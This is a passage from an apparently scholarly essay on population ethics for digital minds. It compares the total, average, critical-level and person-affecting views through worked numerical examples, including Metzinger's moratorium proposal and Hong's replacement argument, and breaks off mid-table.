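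The problem also arises with ordinary probabilities, so ignoring such tiny ones would not solve it. The average view gives extra weight to any hypothesis on which few individuals have welfare. One such hypothesis, which Tarsney mentions, is that relatively simple AI systems are not sentient. Suppose a world has 1,000 humans and 120,000 AI systems, and that either all of the systems are sentient or none are. If they are sentient, an extra unit of welfare for one human or one system raises the average by 1/121,000. If they aren't, an extra unit for one human raises it by 1/1,000, and the systems have no welfare to increase.

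On the average view, helping the human is worth 122 times as much as helping the system if the probability of sentience is 50%, and 2.2 times as much if it is 99%. On the total view, the figures would be 2 and 1.01. So when there are many possible digital minds, the average view can give each of them less weight, compared with a human, than its probability of sentience would suggest.

Someone could keep the average view and change how it deals with risk. Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing expected total welfare by expected population size. This avoids the argument from solipsism, but Tarsney shows that it can favor an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome:

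| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected total / expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 individual at 10 | 9 individuals at 20 | 19 |
| Second | 9 individuals at 11 | 1 individual at 21 | 12 |

The second option has the higher average whichever way the coin lands, but Thomas's method favors the first.

*Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds with the self-indication assumption, the principle that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more individuals exist. In Ava's case, this raises the odds of a world of 10¹⁸ individuals relative to solipsism by a factor of 10¹⁸, which cancels the extra weight the average view gives to a world of one. But the same principle favors an infinite population, and nobody could change the average of an infinite population.

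### Adding up yearly averages

Grill tries to repair the average view by changing the group over which it averages. His sum-of-averages view averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born in each year, then adds up these averages. The ancient Egyptians were born in different years from us, so their welfare makes no difference to whether a birth today is good. A longer future is also better on this view, because each additional year with a positive average adds to the total.

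The view assigns each life to its year of birth because the alternatives can imply that an earlier death is better. For example, counting a life in every year it lasts could imply that the outcome is better if someone with a below-average life dies at 70 instead of 80, even if those ten years would have been good for that person.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that being born in the same year as someone does not make their welfare relevant. The ancient Egyptians, for example, had contemporaries in the Americas who could never have heard of them. It would also be odd for parents to delay having a child because vast numbers of cicadas will hatch that year. Digital minds could raise the same problem. If a company started 120,000 digital minds in one year, a child born that year would barely affect the year's average, while a child born the year before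 might affect theirs 100,000 times more.

The second objection is more serious. The sum-of-averages view can rank an outcome as better even though everyone in it is worse off. Tarsney and colleagues give an example with the same three people in both outcomes:

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | Two people, at 21 and 31 | One person, at 11 | 26 + 11 = 37 |
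| Outcome B | One person, at 30 | Two people, at 10 and 20 | 30 + 15 = 45 |

Everyone has one unit less in B than in A. But the person with 21 in A is born later in B, which raises the average in both periods because that person is below average in the first period and above average in the second.

Parents have little control over when a particular person comes into existence, but the operator of a digital mind could choose its starting date. Suppose an operator plans to run three minds at welfare level 50 and 300 at level 1, in three batches a century apart. If each batch has one mind at 50 and 100 at 1, the three averages add up to about 4.5. If the same 300 minds at level 1 all go in the last batch instead, with every life unchanged, the averages add up to about 101.

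Adding up averages also brings back a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Grill calculates that five billion years of lives at a welfare of 1 would be as good as five million years of lives at 1,000. He is willing to accept this, but he thinks averaging is suitable only for future lives that are worth living, and that we need another way to value bad lives and people who already exist.

### Variable-value views

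Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. An extra life adds a lot of value when the population is small, and less and less as it grows. Thomas Hurka introduced them in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a version called Theory X′ in 1989. In the simplest form, the value of a population of n individuals is:

average welfare × g(n)

The function g rises with population size, but more and more slowly, and never goes above some ceiling. (A more general version also adjusts the average before multiplying.) One function that works is g(n) = n / (n + K), where K is the population size at which g reaches half its ceiling. Since average welfare times n is total welfare, the value becomes:

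total welfare / (n + K)

This is the average we would get if the world also contained K individuals with zero welfare. The table shows the welfare level at which 120,000 digital minds match 1,000 humans with welfare 50.

| K | Break-even digital welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 (average view) | 50 |
| 1,000 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 |
| 1 million | 0.47 |
| Unlimited (total view) | 0.42 |

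The choice of K can therefore matter more than the choice between the total and average views. If K is 1,000, the human population has a value of 25, and no number of digital minds with welfare of 25 or below could match it, because g stays below 1. This is how variable-value views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If K is a million, a budget of this size is too small for the ceiling to make much difference, and the result is close to the total view's.

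It's hard to see how we could choose K. Hurka's idea is attractive when we imagine the human population falling to a few thousand, because each extra life then seems especially valuable. But we can't infer from this whether extra lives should lose most of their value at a population of a million or a trillion. The choice has mattered little in practice while the population has stayed in the billions, but cheap digital minds could make the population many orders of magnitude larger.

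Variable-value views share some of the average view's problems. With this version of g, adding a life improves a population only if its welfare is above total / (n + K). If K is 1,000, adding a good life at 20 to the 1,000 humans makes things worse. Solipsism is still a problem. Tarsney uses the same function with K set at a billion. If the world has 10²² individuals, someone who gives solipsism a one-in-a-billion probability should still count their own interests at least 10,000 times as much as anyone else's.

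### Critical-level views

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defended a different way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On a critical-level view, a new life adds value only by the amount its welfare exceeds a fixed level c, usually above zero. The value of a population is:

(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

If c is 10, each human at 50 adds 40, for a total of 40,000. The 120,000 digital minds match this when each has a welfare of about 10.3, compared with 0.42 on the total view. For any cost ratio R, the break-even welfare is:

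c + (50 − c) / R

With the critical level c at 10, the break-even welfare level for digital minds is about 27.4 at a ratio of 2.3, the central estimate for current chips, and 10.004 at a ratio of 10,000. However cheap digital minds become, any number of digital lives with welfare at 10 or below would be worse than the humans.

The difficulty is that the critical-level view counts lives between 0 and 10 as making things worse, although they are good for those who live them. A population of 120,000 digital minds, each with a welfare of 9, has a value of −120,000. A population of 1,000 digital minds in misery, each at −100, has a value of −110,000, so the view ranks the miserable population higher. Because each mildly good life counts as a small loss, the view ranks enough such lives below any amount of misery.

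The average view has a similar problem, but its losses are limited, because adding minds at welfare level 9 can never pull the average below 9. On a critical-level view, the losses grow without limit as minds are added, so the problem is more serious when many minds are affordable.

A different critical level wouldn't avoid the trade-off. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, explain that if a view assigns each life a number and adds up the numbers, a zero or negative level leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, while a positive level makes any population of terrible lives better than some larger population of good ones. We could avoid both results by saying that adding a life within some range of welfare makes a population that isn't comparable with the original, or that no number of slightly good lives can outweigh a single excellent one.

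Like the average view, a critical-level view gives results that depend on how we count digital minds. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations with 1 unit of welfare each, the total value is −900,000 if each conversation is a separate mind, because each falls 9 units below the critical level. If all the conversations are part of one mind, the value is 99,990.

The length of a digital life causes a similar problem. With a critical level of 10, a mind that runs for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50 adds 40. If we instead run 80 minds for one year each and divide the same welfare equally among them, each has a welfare of 0.625 and the total value is −750. We could make the critical level proportional to the length of a life, but we would need a reason to choose between subjective time and clock time for minds that run at different speeds.

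### How a large background changes the average view

So far we have applied the average view to the 120-to-1 choice as though no one else existed. In practice, there is a background population of individuals who exist whatever we choose. Tarsney and Thomas show that if this population is large enough, the average view ranks our options the same way as a critical-level view.

This is because adding m lives at welfare w to N background individuals with average welfare a changes the average by m(w − a) / (N + m). When N is much larger than m, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the largest m(w − a). A critical-level view with a critical level of a would rank the options the same way.

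Suppose that the digital minds have a welfare of 1 and every background individual has a welfare of 0. With no background population, creating the humans is better on the average view, because their average welfare is 50. If 84,000 background individuals exist, creating either 1,000 humans or 120,000 digital minds gives an average of about 0.59. With any larger background population, creating the digital minds is better on the average view.

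More generally, let X and Y be two possible additions to the population, where X has the higher critical-level value when the critical level is a. Write |X| for the number of individuals in X and V(X) for its critical-level value. The average view also ranks X higher if the number of background individuals is more than:

(|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

In the example, X is the 120,000 digital minds, with a value of 120,000, and Y is the 1,000 humans, with a value of 50,000. The formula gives a threshold of 84,000. If the digital minds had a welfare of 0.5 instead of 1, the two options would be closer in value and the threshold would rise to 594,000.

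Variable-value views behave in the same way when the background population is large enough, but no single size is large enough for all of them, because g can rise as slowly as we like. Some egalitarian views also come to resemble views that add up a separate value for each life, but with priority for the worse off.

These results help explain why, as Spears and Budolfson showed, the average view can favor adding lives barely worth living over excellent ones when a large background population has an average welfare of zero or less. If the background average is positive, the average view can favor adding terrible lives over a larger number of good ones. A critical-level view has only one of these problems.

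### Humans in a mostly digital world

Suppose digital minds already vastly outnumber humans in the background population and have an average welfare of a. We can use some remaining resources to create either 1,000 humans with a welfare of 50 or 120,000 more digital minds. The table shows what the average view recommends for different values of a.

| Background average | How much each human counts | Break-even welfare for the new digital minds |
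|---|---|---|
| −1 | 51 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 40 | 10.33 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | −10 | 59.92 |

On the average view, if existing digital minds have an average welfare of 60, creating humans with good lives at a welfare of 50 would be worse than leaving the resources unused. If the average is −1, creating 120,000 more digital minds at −0.5 would be better than creating 1,000 humans at 50. The new digital minds would have lives not worth living, but they would be slightly better off than average.

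People could take advantage of this. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy holds the average view, while the inhabitants of the Andromeda Galaxy hold the total view. The Andromedans create an enormous number of creatures whose lives are close to neutral and send us proof that they have done so. This brings the background average close to zero, so we start acting as though we held the total view.

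Cheap digital minds would make this trick easier. In the example with digital minds at a welfare of 1, adding just over 84,000 minds with neutral lives would change which option is better on the average view, and these minds would need only as many resources as 700 humans. Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this a strong objection, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way. But it is more worrying if one company can change what everyone else should do according to the average view.

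### How large the background population is

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. This assumes that 10¹¹ were alive at any time and a tenth died each year, for 66 million years. Counting all vertebrates over the past 500 million years raises the total to at least 5 × 10²⁰. Only about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived.

Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a human in an average. Tarsney and Thomas show that weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the estimate for mammals to about 10¹³. That is still about 1,000 times the present human population and far more than 84,000.

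Most of these animals lived short lives and many died very young, so their average welfare was probably close to zero, and perhaps negative. If it was close to zero, the average view gives nearly the same result as the total view in the 120-to-1 example, and the digital minds break even at a welfare of about 0.42 instead of 50. If it was slightly below zero, the break-even level is lower still. The average view's recommendation therefore depends heavily on a speculative estimate of average animal welfare.

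The background population has to be large compared with the populations we are choosing between, so one that is large enough for one choice may be too small for another. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with 10¹⁰ people alive today, who have a welfare of 1, and a possible future population of 10¹⁷, who would have a welfare of 2. There is a 50% chance that a catastrophe will prevent the future population from existing, and the background average is 0. For a one-in-a-billion reduction in that chance, the average view would accept these losses to each person alive today:

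| Background population | Acceptable loss of welfare per person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

The average view closely matches the critical-level view only in the last row. In the middle row, the background makes the future population matter much more, but doubling that population would hardly change the result.

Tarsney and Thomas cite a later estimate by Bostrom that humanity might create 10⁵² digital lives if it settled space. The animals in Earth's past would then be a tiny fraction of all individuals, so under the average view, the value of the outcome would again depend almost entirely on how well the digital minds lived. The whole universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilizations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence and could form a larger background population. But nobody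 knows whether other civilizations exist or how well their members live.

The results also require the total number of individuals to be finite. It's unclear how to define the average welfare of infinitely many individuals, so it's also unclear whether an infinite background population would make the average view match a critical-level view exactly.

Someone who holds the average view could respond by counting only those who live in the part of the future we can affect. This would exclude the ancient Egyptians, extinct animals and unreachable civilizations. Tarsney and Thomas object that we would then have a reason to improve our own part of the universe even if doing so made the universe as a whole worse. They also describe a case in which two people who choose at different times both follow this view, but together reach an outcome that both think is worse than another they could have reached.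 A background population may remain even if we ignore the past, because most of our choices barely change how many humans and animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century.

### Whether people weigh totals or averages

Arguments about these views rely heavily on intuitions about which population is better. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants to test whether most people share those intuitions. They asked whether people give happiness and suffering equal weight, whether they care more about total or average welfare, and whether they value lives that don't yet exist.

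Participants preferred populations with more total welfare, but also those with higher average welfare. They even thought that adding suffering people to a world made it better if the existing inhabitants were suffering more, because this raised the average. When the researchers encouraged them to reflect, participants gave more weight to the total. This suggests that a focus on averages is partly a quick reaction, though it doesn't show that the total view is right.

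Participants also tended to give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* calls a weak asymmetry. The standard total and average views weight the two equally, so on this point they imply a more favorable evaluation of a large digital population in which some minds suffer than most participants would give.

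In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the project, one of the researchers said its main aim was to describe what people think, and that we should be cautious about simply accepting their intuitions. Some participants may also have misunderstood the comparisons. In one experiment, two populations had the same total welfare, but only 35% of participants who saw happy populations and 26% of those who saw unhappy ones recognized this. Some answers that seemed to favor a higher average may therefore have come from people who thought they were choosing the higher total.

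## Whether there is any reason to create new minds

The total, average and critical-level views rank whole populations, so each can imply that adding a mind would make the world better. Person-affecting views hold instead that an outcome is better or worse only, or mainly, because it is better or worse for someone in particular. Shulman and Bostrom give Jan Narveson's slogan as "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people."

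Suppose 1,000 humans exist and could create 120,000 digital minds, each with a welfare of 50. On a strict person-affecting view, we have duties only to those who already exist. The 6 million units of welfare that the digital minds would have are therefore no reason to create them, whether the cost ratio is 120 or a million. Premise 4, that more good lives make an outcome better, is false on this view.

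The low cost of supporting digital minds still matters indirectly. If creating them would lower each human's welfare by 1 unit, then on the strict view there are 1,000 units against creating them and nothing in favor. A lower cost weakens this objection but gives no reason to create the minds. If the minds' work would make the humans better off, the strict view supports creating them, but it would equally support building unconscious machines that did the same work.

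Two milder views are more popular. On weak person-affecting views, existing people count for more, but everyone else still counts. On asymmetric views, we have strong reason not to create miserable lives, but little or no reason to create happy ones.

### The non-identity problem

The best-known difficulty for the strict view is Parfit's non-identity problem. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but would lead to much higher welfare for trillions of people two centuries from now. The policy would also change when and how people conceive children, so those trillions would be different people from the ones who would otherwise have existed.

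Suppose the policy lowers the welfare of each of the 8 billion people now alive by 1 unit, and that 2 trillion later people will each have a welfare of 60 with the policy or 20 without it. The policy then makes total future welfare 80 trillion units higher and present welfare 8 billion units lower. But it doesn't make any of the later people better off than they would have been, because those at 60 would otherwise never have existed, and those at 20, whose lives are worth living, would not exist under the policy. On the strict view, only the loss of 8 billion units counts, so the policy should be rejected.

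Developers of digital minds might often have to choose between creating minds now and creating better-off minds later. If waiting a year would let a developer create minds with a welfare level of 40 instead of 10, the later minds would probably be different individuals, so the minds at 10 couldn't complain that they had missed a better life.

It's less clear what to say when the two minds would be very different in kind. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) discusses an example, in the spirit of David Boonin's work on the problem, in which there seems to be nothing wrong with creating a horse rather than a human who would have higher welfare. If so, it might also be acceptable to build a simple digital mind with a modestly good life rather than a complex one with a better life.

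### Conditional reasons

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) tries to keep Narveson's idea while avoiding the non-identity problem. He argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and he thinks philosophers have gone wrong by treating well-being as something to promote.

Frick compares creating people to making promises. We have a reason to make sure that if we make a promise, we keep it. We can do that by never promising anything, so this reason doesn't favor making promises just because we would keep them. Similarly, we have a reason to make sure that if we create a mind, its life goes well. We can do that by creating a happy mind or by creating none, but not by creating a miserable one. If we are going to create one mind or another, the same kind of reason can favor the one with the better life. On this account,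 being able to afford 120 digital lives for the price of one human life is no more a reason to create them than being able to keep 120 promises is a reason to make them.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this account more plausible than earlier ones but note that it needs two rules of inference as well as the conditional principle. *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Frick treats two distinctions as one when he contrasts "state-regarding" with "bearer-regarding" reasons. He introduces state-regarding reasons as reasons to bring valuable things into existence, but the post argues that he later uses the term differently. This matters because someone could care about individuals for their own sake and also think it good for more of them to exist. The comparison with promises is also open to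 doubt, since keeping a promise seems valuable only because somebody made it, whereas a happy life seems good in itself.

### Incomparable populations and extra weight

Ralf Bader has defended a different view, on which outcomes with different people in them are incomparable. Calling these outcomes equally good would still imply that creating a happy mind can make the world better. Suppose H is a world without a particular digital mind, D is the same world with that mind added at welfare 10, and D+ is the same world with the mind at 50. D+ is better than D, because the mind is better off and nobody is worse off. If H were exactly as good as D, then D+ would be better than H, so creating the mind at welfare 50 would be an improvement. To deny this, we have to say that H is incomparable with both D and D+.

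On this view, we can't rank the human and digital populations in the worked example, however large the cost ratio. But we can't rank the two futures in Pummer's case either, so anyone who holds this view has to accept the non-identity problem rather than solve it. Taken strictly, the view also implies that adding a mind in agony doesn't make the world worse. Any objection to creating that mind would have to rest on something other than a ranking of outcomes.

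Weak person-affecting views avoid both results because they count everyone's welfare. Suppose creating some digital minds would reduce existing humans' total welfare by 50 units, and each of those units counts k times as much as a unit for a new mind. At a cost ratio of 120, the new minds' welfare makes up for the loss if 120 × w is at least 50 × k, where w is the welfare of each new mind.

| Weight on existing people (k) | Break-even digital welfare, cost ratio 120 | Break-even digital welfare, cost ratio 10,000 |
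|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 41.7 | 0.5 |

A fixed weight therefore raises the standard digital lives must meet, but a large enough fall in their cost cancels the effect. The weight would have to rise with the cost ratio to protect existing people however cheap new minds become, and it's hard to see why it should.

### A cycle of choices

Creating minds can also lead to demands to share with them later. Take Huemer's three worlds again, but make the extra people digital minds. In A, a million humans live at 100. In A+, the same humans live at 101, helped by 99 million digital minds at 1. In Z, all 100 million have a welfare of 3. If we compare the worlds two at a time, a person-affecting view is likely to rank them as follows:

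- **A+ over A:** the humans gain, and the digital minds have lives worth living.
- **Z over A+:** the same individuals exist in both, and the digital minds gain 198 million units while the humans lose 98 million.
- **A over Z:** the humans are 97 units better off each, and the digital minds have no claim to exist.

Whichever of the three worlds we choose, we should have chosen another. Thomas finds a similar cycle and doesn't consider it a strong objection to the asymmetry, because he is ranking choices rather than the goodness of outcomes. But we still need to know what to do when all three are available.

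If we consider only the humans, we should choose A+, creating the minds and never sharing with them. That seems unfair to the digital minds, who would be better off in Z. A two-step rule based on a proposal by Partha Dasgupta avoids this. First, we discard any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of individuals, which rules out A+. Then we choose the remaining outcome that is best for those who exist in every case, which is A. Under this rule, the humans shouldn't create the minds, because they would then have to share with them. But if Z had even one more digital mind than A+, the first step would no longer rule out A+, and we would choose it.

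Thomas instead borrows a method from voting theory. We measure the strength of each reason and compare the chains of reasons leading from one option to another. A chain is as strong as its weakest reason. If good new lives can't make up for losses to existing people, the reasons in the list have strengths of 1 million, 100 million and 97 million. The chain from A through A+ to Z has a strength of 1 million, so the reason to prefer A to Z is stronger, and we should choose A.

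The method can give a much less attractive answer if the new minds would greatly benefit their creators. In the discussion of a post by Pablo (2019), *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, a commenter called Stijn gives this example:

| Option | Existing person | 1,000 new individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 400 | 0 each |
| 3 | −100 | 1 each |

The reason to move from option 1 to option 2 has a strength of 300, and the reason to move from 2 to 3 has a strength of 500. The chain from 1 to 3 has the lower of the two strengths, 300. The reason to move back from 3 to 1 has a strength of only 200, so the method selects option 3, which leaves the existing person with a life not worth living. Without option 2, it would select option 1. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, suggests we could face such a choice if we could create artificial minds and exploit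 them for our own benefit.

### What changes once the minds exist

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the complications of person-affecting views no longer apply once digital minds exist. Someone who saw no reason to create them must then count their welfare like anyone else's. If a company creates 120,000 minds because they are profitable, the strict person-affecting view gives them the same standing as 120,000 existing humans with the same interests, even though that view gave nobody a reason to create them.

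Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar for an argument against creating beings with stronger claims to resources than humans, which is that creating them could oblige us to give up what we have. Agar was writing about "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being, but digital minds that are cheap to support could have the same effect through their numbers.

If only minds that already exist matter, our reasons can also change awkwardly suddenly. Suppose an operator will switch on a million minds on Tuesday, and a small repair on Monday would prevent them from suffering. On Monday the operator has no reason to make the repair for the minds' sake, but on Tuesday the operator has a very strong reason, when it may be too late. We could avoid this by also counting everyone who will exist whatever we choose. But if the repair would change which minds come into existence,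 the non-identity problem returns.

Low costs can also benefit digital minds that already exist, because extra hardware can give them more subjective time, which it can't do for humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that this is especially relevant to person-affecting views, because the benefit goes to someone who already exists. Suppose the resources for one year of human life could instead give an existing digital mind 120 more years of experience, each as good as the human's year. Someone who rejects premise 4 would have no reason to use those resources to create 120 new minds, but might still have a strong reason to speed up the existing one.

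A single digital mind could therefore have a claim to as many resources as a large population. The claim depends on measuring welfare in subjective time, which Mogensen disputes. It would also weaken if additional years became less valuable to the mind, or if the mind changed so much over thousands of subjective years that the later years no longer benefited the same individual.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

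Many people who see no reason to create happy minds still think it would be wrong to create miserable ones. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first stating this pair of views, in 1967. In Thomas's version, we choose between creating nobody and creating some additional people, with no effect on anyone else. We ought not to create them if their lives would certainly be bad, and we are permitted but not required to create them if their lives would certainly be good.

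In a talk on his paper, Thomas explains the usual motivation for this view. If we create someone who has a bad life, they are our victim and have a complaint against us, but if we don't create someone who would have had a good life, nobody exists to complain. Many people find this intuitive, but it's unclear how widely the intuition is shared. Dean Spears reported in 2020 that nearly three-quarters of participants in an experiment saw a reason to create a person just because that person would be happy. *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (Aaron, 2022) argues that confounding factors make the experiment invalid, but also warns that people can come to accept the asymmetry by misinterpreting their own intuitions.

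On an asymmetric view, a high cost ratio matters mainly because the same money could produce more suffering. Being able to create 120 digital lives instead of one adds nothing to our reasons for creating them if they would be good, but it makes the potential harm 120 times greater if they would be bad. Even if digital welfare were positive on balance, as the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed slightly expected, a vast number of lives could still be miserable.

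### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) argues for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a huge increase in conscious experiences that the systems having them would avoid if they could. He thinks one such explosion already happened when evolution produced animals with complex nervous systems, and he wants to prevent a second.

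He starts from the principle that we should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Artificial consciousness could increase it dramatically and irreversibly, and we can't calculate the risk because we lack good theories of consciousness and suffering. He concludes that we should hold off while we try to understand them better. Depending on what we learn, the ban could end early or continue beyond 2050.

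Metzinger also suggests that companies might create suffering deliberately, because a system that suffers when it fails, and can't switch the suffering off, might learn faster. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether something else could do the same job as pain without suffering. Metzinger lists four conditions that he thinks any suffering being must meet, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself that makes its experiences feel like its own. If he is right, designers could prevent suffering by making sure a system fails to meet at least one of them.

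*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error, and describes him as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering. But Metzinger claims only that there is a risk, and he thinks artificial systems might suffer in ways we can't imagine. His argument doesn't depend on their suffering being like ours.

Metzinger's first step, that we need a very good reason to risk increasing the total amount of suffering, is easier to challenge. Having a child also carries that risk, and most people don't think parents need a very good reason to take it. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. Someone who gives the two equal weight could regard the prospect of many happy digital minds as a very good reason. Metzinger also concedes that the research we need to prevent artificial suffering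 might be the first thing to cause it, and that people could misuse a better understanding of suffering to cause more of it.

### How much suffering there could be

Mogensen and colleagues report that Saad and Bradley argued in 2022 that digital suffering could soon exceed all the suffering in Earth's biological history. They also fear that people will treat digital minds as mere tools. They compare the danger to factory farming, which developed even though people thought animals deserved moral concern.

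We can roughly test the claim using the earlier estimate that all mammals since the dinosaurs amount to about 10¹³ lives, after weighting by lifespan and cortical neurons. Suppose each digital life contains as much suffering as one of these weighted lives. A trillion digital minds running at human speed would live 10¹³ lifetimes of 80 years in 800 years. The 1.3 billion minds in Shiller's median projection for 2050 would take about 600,000 years, even if they ran continuously. Including fish and other animals would raise the total that digital minds have to exceed.

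So the claim requires either an enormous number of minds or suffering much more intense than most animals experience. Low running costs make an enormous number possible. A trillion minds as efficient as the human brain would need about 20 trillion watts, roughly as much power as the world uses now. On current chips, they would need about 50 times that.

Mogensen and colleagues suggest that how developers treat digital minds during training could matter most for their welfare, because training takes so much computation. But if developers then run a million copies for decades, those copies will use far more computation than the training run considered earlier, so most of the minds' experience will probably occur after training.

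An objection to both Metzinger's argument and Saad and Bradley's is that digital minds may be impossible, as some biological theories of consciousness imply. Mogensen and colleagues think these theories are too uncertain to settle the matter, but they also warn against assuming that AI systems are moral patients, which could lead us to waste a great deal of effort protecting software that can't suffer.

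### When we don't know how lives will go

Anyone creating digital minds would be unsure how well they would live, and the asymmetry alone doesn't settle how to handle that uncertainty. One simple approach is to count only expected harm. Thomas objects with an example in which we can create Eve, whose welfare depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands on heads or tails, she has an excellent life (welfare 100). In the extremely unlikely event that it lands on its edge, she has a slightly bad life (welfare −1). Counting only expected harm would rule out creating Eve, having almost any child, or creating almost any digital mind.

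Thomas proposes three principles for such choices:

- We should treat two choices alike if each individual faces the same chances in both, even if their good and bad luck coincides differently.
- In each possible situation, what matters is how many individuals would get each set of outcomes, not who they are.
- It makes no difference if we multiply the number of people by giving everyone clones with identical prospects.

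He proves that if a theory follows these principles, how it ranks options without risk determines how it ranks options with risk. Suppose we can create a digital mind with a 90% chance of welfare 10 and a 10% chance of −10. The third principle implies that we should treat this like creating ten minds that all share the same luck. The first allows us to rearrange their luck so that exactly one of them always has a bad life, and the second implies that it doesn't matter which one. So creating one mind with a 10% risk of misery is equivalent to creating nine happy minds and one that is certain to be miserable.

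If the first choice is permissible, so is the second. Thomas concludes that good lives can offset bad ones. They can justify creating a mixed population, but they don't make it obligatory when we could create nobody.

### Offsetting bad lives with good ones

Thomas calls a view "hard" if good new lives can offset bad new lives but not losses to existing people, and "soft" if they can offset both. Suppose creating 120 digital minds would reduce existing humans' welfare by 30 units, and that 100 of the minds would have a welfare of 10 and the other 20 a welfare of −10. The good lives could offset the bad ones on either view, but they could offset the humans' loss only on a soft view.

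| View | Strength of the reason to create the minds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1,000 − 200 − 30 = 770 | Required |
| Soft offsetting | 0 | Permitted |
| Hard offsetting | −30 | Forbidden |
| Harms only | −200 − 30 = −230 | Forbidden |

A soft view always permits us to maximize expected total welfare, as the total view requires. A hard view forbids creating digital minds if doing so would make existing people worse off overall, however good the minds' lives would be.

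Shulman and Bostrom mention asymmetric views that require us to keep the net welfare of the future above zero. If many digital minds were going to suffer, such a view could make it very important to create enough happy super-beneficiaries to offset that suffering.

Thomas's "wide" views can also lead to this result. In non-identity cases, these views treat different people much as if they were the same people with different levels of welfare. Suppose one program would create 20 minds at −10, while another would create 20 different minds at −10 and 100 at 10. The second program has an average welfare of about 6.7. A wide view matches 20 of its 120 minds, at that average, with the 20 in the first program, so the strength of the reason to choose it is:

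20 × 6.7 − 20 × (−10) ≈ 333

The other 100 minds don't add to this, because their average welfare is positive. We would therefore have to choose the second program over the first, even though it has just as many miserable minds. But if the same 20 miserable minds would exist in both programs, on the wide view we would have no reason to add the happy ones. It's hard to believe that the identity of the miserable minds should matter this much, especially when an operator could easily replace one digital mind with another.

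Thomas also compares two ways of improving humanity's long-term future that require the same sacrifice from people alive now. One prevents extinction. The other replaces a future in which lives are barely worth living on average, and some are bad, with a future of very good lives. If the bad lives contain enough suffering to outweigh the sacrifice, all four of his main views rule out doing nothing. All four permit improving the future lives, and two require it, but none requires preventing extinction. For digital minds, this suggests that improving a population that would otherwise include great suffering is more important than ensuring that a large population exists.

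If digital minds are cheap to support, it is harder to accept that creating happy minds can offset the suffering of others. Suppose a company runs 1,000 miserable minds, each with a welfare of −100. On this view, it could offset their suffering by creating 2,000 minds with a welfare of 50 each, using only the resources needed to support 17 humans. The miserable minds would be no better off and would not have been compensated.

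One response is to give extra weight to suffering. Thomas allows that we could be averse to risk when creating a single mind, which by his principles means being averse to inequality when creating many. But if suffering counted twice as much, the company could create 4,000 happy minds, using the resources of 33 humans. As with extra weight for existing people, a fixed multiplier provides little protection if minds need few enough resources. To rule out this offsetting altogether, we would have to say that some suffering is so bad that no number of happy lives can make up for it.

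## Whether digital minds should replace humans

Several of the theories discussed so far rank a population with no humans above a mixed one, provided the digital minds live well enough. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, turns this into an argument for replacing humanity and then looks for a theory that blocks it. He assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. (He sets aside doubts about whether AI systems can have welfare, since humanity's case would be much easier to make if they couldn't.)

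The argument rests on a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement. Under this principle, any population containing a happy human would be better if ten of these digital minds took that human's place and everything else stayed the same. Suppose 100 humans use all available resources. Replacing one of them leaves 99 humans and 10 digital minds, which is a better population according to the principle. Each further replacement is also an improvement, and after 100 steps there are 1,000 digital minds and no humans. If "better than" is transitive, this last population is the best of the series.

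### Which theories accept the replacement

Give each human a welfare of 50 and each digital mind 5,000. On any view that adds up a value for each life, we only need to compare the human's value with that of the ten digital minds:

| View | Value of the human | Value of the ten digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 50 | 50,000 |
| Critical-level view, critical level 10 | 40 | 49,900 |
| Prioritarianism, using square roots | 7.1 | 707 |
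| Prioritarianism, ignoring welfare above 50 | 7.1 | 71 |

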